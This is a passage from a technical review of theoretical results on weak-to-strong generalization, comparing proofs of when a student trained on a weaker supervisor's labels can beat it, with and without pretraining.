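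We can also infer how much the student can gain, assuming that the inputs vary equally in every direction and ignoring the noise in individual training steps. The loss on weak labels then depends only on the angle between student and supervisor, so training moves the student along the shortest arc between them. If their initial errors are unrelated, some point on the arc is closer to v\* than either end. The table shows the closest the student gets to v\* when the supervisor is at 60 degrees.

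| Student's starting correlation | Starting angle | Closest angle during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 60.0° |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 59.6° |
| 0.4 | 66.4° | 54.1° |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 41.3° |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 25.0° |

The student in effect averages its own estimate with the supervisor's, as in the blend of rules above. A student starting at 0.4 is worse than its supervisor but can still improve on it by about six degrees. A student starting at 0.1 can improve on it by less than half a degree, which would be hard to see in a simulation. A random start in 10,000 dimensions contributes almost nothing to the average.

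On this account, the benefit of prior knowledge grows gradually, with no threshold below which a gain is impossible. The account also gives a better reason than the failure theorem to expect no gain from a student without prior knowledge. Even if such a student learns successfully, it learns the supervisor's direction from the weak labels, and it has no information that would bring it closer to the truth during training.

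### More labels or a different algorithm

Whether a randomly initialized student fails depends on how many labels it gets and how it trains. Yao and colleagues allow a number of labels proportional to *d* because real experiments use a few thousand examples with models a few thousand units wide. Standard training needs roughly *d*<sup>*p*−1</sup> examples, where *p* is the information exponent, or 100 million for *d* = 10,000 and *p* = 3. Collecting that many correct labels would be hard, but using that many weak labels may be practical because a small model can produce them easily. In this theoretical model, however, so many weak labels would only teach the student to match its supervisor.

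Transforming the labels can reduce the number of examples needed much further. The labels z³ − 3z have no linear or quadratic trend, but their squares have a quadratic one, because inputs far along the hidden direction tend to have large labels of either sign. Squaring therefore lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. Awano and Suzuki cite an earlier algorithm that uses a transformation to learn polynomial functions from about *d* examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yao and colleagues' student fails with close to this number of examples, so its failure is partly due to their training method.

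Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical students, such as random-feature networks, can succeed without pretraining. They claim only that pretraining is necessary for large language models. Their theorem does not describe such models, though, so this claim depends mainly on the checkpoint experiments.

### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

When a skill is half-known, the student starts closer to the hidden direction than a random start would put it, but without a good estimate of it. In Awano and Suzuki's analysis, the student's prior knowledge is a subspace of *s* dimensions that contains the hidden direction. In the half-known version of Tarn, the subspace would be the twelve general properties of a position, and the direction would be the way they combine. A random start within 100 dimensions typically has a correlation of 0.1 with the hidden direction, compared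 with 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

The table gives the approximate number of examples required when d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that does not know the subspace | *d*<sup>*p*−1</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Supervisor that starts in the subspace | *d*<sup>*p*/2</sup>*s*<sup>(*p*−2)/2</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
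| Student | *s*<sup>3/2</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |

The student needs ten million times fewer examples than a supervisor that starts in the same subspace, so the starting point alone cannot explain the difference. Nearly all the student's training inputs also lie in the subspace, because Awano and Suzuki assume that a pretrained model generates inputs relevant to the task. This removes most of the noise from the other 9,900 dimensions. The student also trains on transformed labels, which lowers the exponent from 4 to 2 for the symmetric functions they consider. A supervisor given the same inputs and label transformation would presumably need far fewer examples too.

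The theorem shows that the student learns efficiently, but not that it becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target. The theorem's upper bound on the error in the student's direction cannot be smaller than the supervisor's error. Awano and Suzuki instead emphasize that the student keeps its other skills. It retains the directions it learned for other tasks if those tasks have many more neurons than the target task and overlap little with the target's subspace. They also prove that ordinary finetuning on correct labels can make the student forget tasks similar to the target. The two training methods they compare use different inputs as well as different labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels themselves protect other skills.

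Knowing the subspace could still produce a large gain in accuracy, for the reason suggested by Charikar and colleagues' geometry. Suppose the supervisor's correlation with the target is 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees, and its error is spread evenly over all 10,000 dimensions. Only about 1% of its squared error lies inside the student's 100-dimensional subspace. The rest doesn't affect the supervisor's labels on inputs from that subspace, so a student trained on those inputs would learn a direction only about 3 degrees from the target. This advantage disappears if the supervisor's error lies entirely within the subspace. The calculation goes beyond what Awano and Suzuki prove, and their method of constructing a supervisor starts it in the subspace, which would leave less error for the student to filter out.

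### Already knowing the hard part

A student can also have one component of a skill and lack another. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes a target that is the sum of an easy function of one hidden direction, with an information exponent of 1, and a hard function of another, with a higher exponent. The paper's analogy is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easier to learn but specific to that language.

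The supervisor starts with random weights and takes one large-batch training step on correct labels, with a number of examples proportional to *d*. It learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining, and after one step on the supervisor's labels it has learned the easy direction and kept the hard one.

In this model, weak labels teach the student the easy direction, which it did not know before. It could not have learned the hard direction from the supervisor. A student may therefore be able to learn a new skill from weak labels if it already knows the difficult parts. In Tarn, a student that has learned from Go how to read long sequences of moves might need weak labels only for a simple new rule, such as a bonus for playing near the edge.

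The theorem proves that the student's weights align with both directions, but not that its answers are more accurate than the supervisor's. It also covers only one training step. The labels contain almost no information about the hard direction, so further training on them could undo the student's alignment with it.

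## Proofs that a student without pretraining can succeed

The student in the failure theorem cannot learn its target even from correct labels. An untrained network can learn many other targets, but this doesn't show that it will drop its supervisor's errors. Several papers prove that it can, but each proof requires something other than pretraining to favor the target over the errors.

### A student with more random features

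In the main counterexample, the student's only advantage is its size. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study supervisors and students that are both two-layer networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√m) × [w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + w<sub>m</sub>σ(u<sub>m</sub>·x)]

Each *u* is a random list of numbers, and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the weights *w*. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels, so all its error comes from having too few units. The student has far more units (infinitely many, in the simplest version). Its weights start at zero, and it trains on the supervisor's answers to an unlimited supply of inputs.

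Any function of the inputs is a sum of basic patterns, from broad trends to fine ripples, and the student learns each pattern at its own rate. If the supervisor's answers contain pattern *i* with coefficient c<sub>i</sub>, then after training for time *t* the student's answers contain it with coefficient

(1 − e<sup>−ψ<sub>i</sub>t</sup>) × c<sub>i</sub>

The architecture and the distribution of inputs determine the rate ψ<sub>i</sub>, which is higher for broad patterns. The supervisor's answers are combinations of a limited number of random functions, each containing both broad patterns and fine ripples, so its approximation of a broad target includes some ripples that the target lacks. A student that stops training early has learned the broad pattern but very little of the ripples.

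Suppose the target is one broad pattern with a coefficient of 1, and the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is the closest approximation to the target that its features allow, its coefficient on the target pattern is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This shortfall accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of the error, and unwanted patterns account for the other 0.09. For simplicity, assume there is only one unwanted pattern, with a coefficient of 0.3. The student learns the target pattern at a rate of 1 and the unwanted one at a rate of 0.01.

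| Training time | Coefficient on target pattern | Coefficient on unwanted pattern | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

At time 7, the student's error is about a ninth of the supervisor's. A very wide network trained on correct labels would reach zero error, so the PGR, calculated from errors, is 0.89. If we swap the two rates, the student learns the unwanted pattern first. Its error then falls toward 0.1 but never below it.

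The example also shows why the gain is limited. The student can shrink the supervisor's coefficients but not enlarge them, so its coefficient on the target never exceeds 0.9 and its error never falls below 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar limit in general. When the target is scaled to an average square of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's. A student can therefore improve only a little on a poor supervisor. In the single-pattern case, if the supervisor's error is 0.8, the student's is at least 0.64, so the PGR is at most 0.2. A chain of very wide students would not help, because each one can only shrink the target's coefficient further.

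Medvedev and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to a student that starts from pretrained weights. Such a student may already have a coefficient above 0.9 on the target, which extra width cannot give it. The limit also applies to squared error, not accuracy. A student that has learned only the right pattern, with a coefficient of 0.3, has a large squared error but always gets the sign of the answer right. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies classification on features that stand in for pretrained ones. It proves that, under certain conditions, the student's accuracy goes from random guessing to perfect as the number of weak labels grows.

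Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can come close to the quadratic limit. Their inputs lie on a sphere in *d* dimensions, which lets them sort patterns by degree: linear trends have degree 1, quadratic ones degree 2 and so on. If the target has degree *k* and the supervisor has *d*<sup>α</sup> units, with α greater than *k*, then

supervisor's error ≈ *d*<sup>−(α−k)</sup> and student's error ≈ *d*<sup>−2(α−k)</sup>

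when the student stops at the right time. For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions and a supervisor with a million units, this gives errors of roughly 1/100 and 1/10,000, ignoring constants. Nearly all of the supervisor's unwanted patterns are too complex for its width to represent properly, so the student learns them late. The result relies on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette did not prove for ReLU networks, though it matched their simulations closely.

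The right stopping time depends on the target. If the target mixes several degrees, the student may need to stop early to keep out errors but train longer to learn the target's finer parts, and the improvement can then be less than quadratic. The architecture must also be able to express the target. A ReLU network of this kind cannot learn patterns of odd degree 3 or higher, and one with tanh units learns only odd degrees.

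This student has no latent competence, since its features are random and its initial answer to every question is zero. Instead of pretraining, it relies on an architecture that learns broad patterns first, which works when the target is broader than the supervisor's mistakes.

### A better-regularized student

Regularization is a penalty that discourages large weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a student that is no larger than its supervisor and outperforms it only by using a better penalty. The correct answer in this model is β·x plus random noise with variance σ², where β is an unknown list of *d* weights. Supervisor and student both use ridge regression, which minimizes

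average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The supervisor trains on *n* noisy labels. The student trains on the supervisor's answers to new inputs, with its own value of λ.

When *n* and *d* are large, the best penalty for the supervisor is λ = σ²d/n. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that the student can never be more accurate than its supervisor if the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value. If the supervisor's penalty is below it and the student has more examples than weights, the student is more accurate whenever its own penalty is sufficiently small. If the student has fewer examples than weights, its penalty has to fall within a certain range, and in some settings no penalty works.

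Take 500 weights, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, as in one of the paper's simulations, and let β have a squared length of 1. A supervisor with no penalty has an expected error of 0.333, leaving out the noise in the test answers. With unlimited weak labels, the student's penalty simply multiplies the supervisor's weights by 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 1/3 multiplies them by 0.75, and the student's error is

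0.25² + 0.75² × 0.333 = 0.25

With the best penalty, the supervisor would have had an error of 0.236. The student recovers most of the accuracy its supervisor lost through poor training, but it cannot do better than a well-trained supervisor, because a supervisor with the best penalty already uses all the information about β in its data and the student has no other source of information.

The gain can also disappear on yes-or-no tasks. Multiplying every weight by 0.75 shrinks the student's outputs without changing their sign, so in this example the student would classify every input as its supervisor does.

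The student has no latent competence here, but it also gains none that the supervisor lacked. It relies on the true weights being small, and someone has to choose the penalty without correct labels to check it against. In the paper's other ridge model, well-suited features let the student beat even a well-tuned supervisor. According to the paper, this advantage could come from either pretraining or an architecture suited to the task.

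### Learning a clue the supervisor cannot use

*From Linear to Nonlinear* provides the clearest case of an untrained student learning something its supervisor can't express. Each input has three patches, two with clues to the answer and one with random noise. The paper compares this to recognizing a dog from its face, an easy clue, or its tail, a harder one. Some inputs have two easy clues, some have two hard ones and some have one of each.

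Each hard clue comes in two versions that are exact opposites but have the same meaning. The supervisor is linear, so any weight that raises its score for one version lowers it for the other. On inputs with only hard clues, it is right exactly half the time. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights, and it can use a separate filter for each version. It learns the hard clue as follows:

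1. The supervisor learns the easy clue from correct labels.
2. It uses the easy clue to label the mixed inputs, nearly always correctly.
3. The student sees the hard clue next to these correct labels and learns what it means.
4. The student can then answer inputs that have only hard clues, where the supervisor was guessing.

In one simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy clues, 30% had both kinds and 30% had only hard clues. The supervisor scored 85.1%, about what it would get by answering the first two groups perfectly and guessing on the third. Of every 60 inputs with a hard clue, it labels about 45 correctly (all 30 mixed inputs and about 15 of the hard-only ones), so the hard clue usually appears with the correct label. Without the mixed inputs, half of these labels would be wrong and the student could not learn the clue from them. The proof requires mixed inputs to outnumber hard-only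 ones by a large constant factor, although the simulation worked with equal numbers.

The student also needs enough labels. Let *n* be their number, *p* the share of mixed inputs, *s* the strength of the hard clue and σ² the variance of the noise in each of *d* dimensions. The outcome depends on

n p² s⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

If this ratio is above a certain constant, a student that trains until it fits every weak label still has almost no error on new inputs. If the ratio is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The paper does not give values for the constants, but its simulations are consistent with the theorem. In the two runs mentioned earlier, the ratio is about 0.5 with 75 labels, where the student only matched its supervisor, and 13.5 with 2,000 labels, where it outperformed its supervisor.

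With 20,000 labels, the student was almost perfect early in training and then got worse as it began to fit the incorrect labels. The proof for this case covers only a student that stops training early.

A test on handwritten digits was less convincing. The researchers joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even, dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness, and surrounded each digit with noise. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. With 1,000 weak labels, a convolutional student scored 88.3% and its supervisor 85.9%. With 500 labels, the student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor, and with 2,500 it was 0.7 points better. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the student's accuracy was between 1.2 and 4 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

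The theoretical student had no latent competence, since its random weights had no relation to the hard clue. Its architecture suits the task because it examines each patch separately and can treat opposite patterns alike. The data also help because hard clues appear next to easy ones. Similarly, in Tarn, a supervisor that recognizes only moves that capture stones could teach a student about a subtler shape if that shape often accompanies a capture.

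### Averaging over possible supervisors

A supervisor trained on a different random sample would make somewhat different mistakes. As with the judges of a Tarn move, averaging many such supervisors would cancel the errors that vary between them (the variance) but not those they share (the bias). Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, analyze when a student can approach this kind of average while learning from only one supervisor. For squared error, they prove that

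student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + remainder

All of these are averages over inputs and over the random training of supervisor and student. The remainder is zero if the student's answers equal the average answers of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. A student that cannot record every detail of its supervisor would have turned out the same under many other supervisors, and it does well if its answers are close to their average. Unlike Charikar and colleagues' theorem, this result does not require the student's features to be able to express the correct answers.

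Xu and colleagues work out an example in which the remainder vanishes. The supervisor is a linear model whose *d* weights are random, with mean vector *m* and variance *B* each. The student is a ridge regression on a very large number of random features, trained on *n* weak labels, where *n* is less than *d*. The disagreement approaches B(1 − n/d), so the student is guaranteed a gain of that size.

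The assumptions of this example make the gain less impressive than it looks. The length of *m* stays bounded as *d* grows, and the inputs are scaled so that *m* contributes only about ‖m‖²/d to the average squared answer, which approaches zero. The random scatter contributes *B*, so the supervisor's answers are almost entirely noise unrelated to the truth. The student does better because it has too few labels to reproduce more than a fraction n/d of this noise. Reducing the number of labels increases the gain, and a model that always answered zero would be more accurate than either the student or the supervisor. This is an inference from the stated assumptions. Xu and colleagues present the example as showing that a larger student makes weak-to-strong generalization easier to observe.

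The student in the example has no latent competence and acquires none. The general inequality is compatible with real learning, but it doesn't establish what would bring a student close to the average supervisor on a task where supervisors know something.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They trained several supervisors on separate portions of the data and had a student learn from their averaged labels. Its loss was lower than that of students with a single supervisor, and the gap was smaller for larger students. The theory predicts both results. But the students were pretrained GPT-2 and Qwen models, and most of their loss was bias, which averaging does not remove.

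### Neighbors that outvote errors

Suppose a crude supervisor labels a review positive even though it calls the film "incredibly dull." The supervisor would label most paraphrases of the review correctly. A student that gives similar reviews similar answers cannot copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem with two conditions.

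The first is robustness, which means that the student gives most examples the same answer as their neighbors. Neighbors can be paraphrases, nearby points in some representation or any other symmetric relation. The second is expansion, which ensures that wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. If a sizable group makes up a share *p* of the correctly labeled examples, its neighbors must include at least a share *c* × *p* of the wrongly labeled ones. The theorem needs this only for groups that the student could produce by answering some examples correctly and others incorrectly.

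The bound applies separately to each class, such as positive reviews:

student's error ≤ 2αu / (1 − 2α) + D + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, *u* is the share of examples on which the student is not robust, and *D* is the share on which it disagrees with the weak labels. If α is 20%, *u* is 3%, *D* is 20% and *c* is 0.9, the three terms are 2%, 20% and −7%, so the student's error is at most 15%. If *c* were 0.5, the last term would be +5% and the bound would be 27%, which is above the supervisor's error rate and so doesn't guarantee improvement.

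Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" and gives no label when the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
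| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected many errors on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but none overall on positive ones. It also classified reviews the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

Lang and colleagues explain that a student that sees only word counts could fail completely, because it can put all its weight on the same two words and reproduce the rule exactly. Pretraining made the difference in this case. SentenceBERT already places reviews with similar meanings close together, so a student that uses it has some latent competence.

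Pretraining is not one of the theorem's conditions, however, so an untrained network could also satisfy them. The network would need a notion of similarity that matches the target. In the version of Tarn with random cell values, moves onto the same cell could count as neighbors. Random errors would then have many correctly labeled neighbors, while a consistent mistake about the corners would have none. In the version with three secret cells, adding one stone can reverse the answer, so positions that look alike often have different labels and smoothness becomes a disadvantage.

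### Comparing the proofs

The failure theorem and the successes differ in several ways at once.

| | Target | Weak labels | Training | Supervisor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, fails (Yao and colleagues) | No linear or quadratic trend | Proportional to *d* | One pass, adjusting a single direction | Irrelevant, since correct labels also fail |
| More random features (Medvedev and colleagues) | Made of patterns the student learns early | Unlimited | Output weights only, stopped early | Mostly in patterns the student learns late |
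| Better regularization | Linear | Proportional to *d* | Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty | Noise that the supervisor should have suppressed |
| ReLU student of a linear supervisor | Clues that a single filter can detect | Enough for the hard clue to stand out | Adjusts the features, with early stopping if labels are plentiful | Guesses on hard-only inputs |
| Averaging example (Xu and colleagues) | Unrelated to the supervisor's answers | Fewer than the supervisor has weights | Ridge regression on random features | Almost all of the answer |
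| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | Usually the same for neighbors | Not specified | Any method that gives neighbors the same answer | Close to correctly labeled examples |

The two sets of results are consistent because they concern different students. Apart from the averaging example, the positive results are about students that could learn the target well from correct labels. They show that such a student can avoid some of its supervisor's errors without pretraining.

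Some of the difference arises because Medvedev and colleagues assume unlimited labeled data. A network of random tanh features can represent the target z³ − 3z, which a randomly initialized student fails to learn. But in 200 dimensions there are about 1.35 million distinct cubic terms. A student that cannot adjust its features has to estimate how much of each one the target contains, and that takes far more than a few thousand labels.

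More labels would not be enough for the student in the failure theorem either, since they would only teach it to match its supervisor. To do better, a student needs a target it can learn from the available labels, and its supervisor's errors must be harder to learn than that target. Pretraining can provide both conditions, but in the positive results they come from the architecture, the penalty or the data.

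### Whether pretraining makes the gains reliable

Yao and colleagues accept that untrained students can succeed in theory. In an appendix, they reply to several of these proofs, arguing that random initialization often leads to failure on complex, high-dimensional tasks and that pretraining is the "practical blessing" that makes the effect reliable in language models. They see Lang and colleagues' theorem as support for their view, because they think a language model becomes suitably robust only through pretraining.

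Their reply misdescribes the main counterexample by attributing wider students' success to their ability to capture signals that the supervisor cannot represent. This is true of the ReLU student that learns the hard clue. But the random-feature student improves on its supervisor by leaving out fine patterns that the supervisor wrongly included, and at the best stopping time its answers are simpler than the supervisor's.

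The practical point is still good, because in every positive result researchers chose a target that the student's architecture favors, and nobody knows how to choose an architecture that favors "helpful reply" over "long reply." For an untrained network reading text, length and common words are probably among the easiest patterns to learn, and a small supervisor's errors often follow the same cues. The student would then learn the error before the target, the opposite of the two-pattern example, so early stopping would keep the error and lose the target. Pretraining can reverse this order by making meaning easier to learn than it would be from raw text.

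Yao and colleagues also claim necessity, which is a stronger claim than reliability. Their evidence for necessity comes mainly from checkpoint experiments in which each student had only 4,000 weak labels. By contrast, the chess models that outplayed their sources without pretraining learned from large collections of games. Pretrained students are not always reliable either, since some chess and reward-modeling students ended up worse than their zero-shot baseline or their supervisor. The evidence supports a narrower version of the reply, that a student without pretraining is unlikely to learn enough to outperform a competent supervisor when a language task comes with only a few thousand weak labels.
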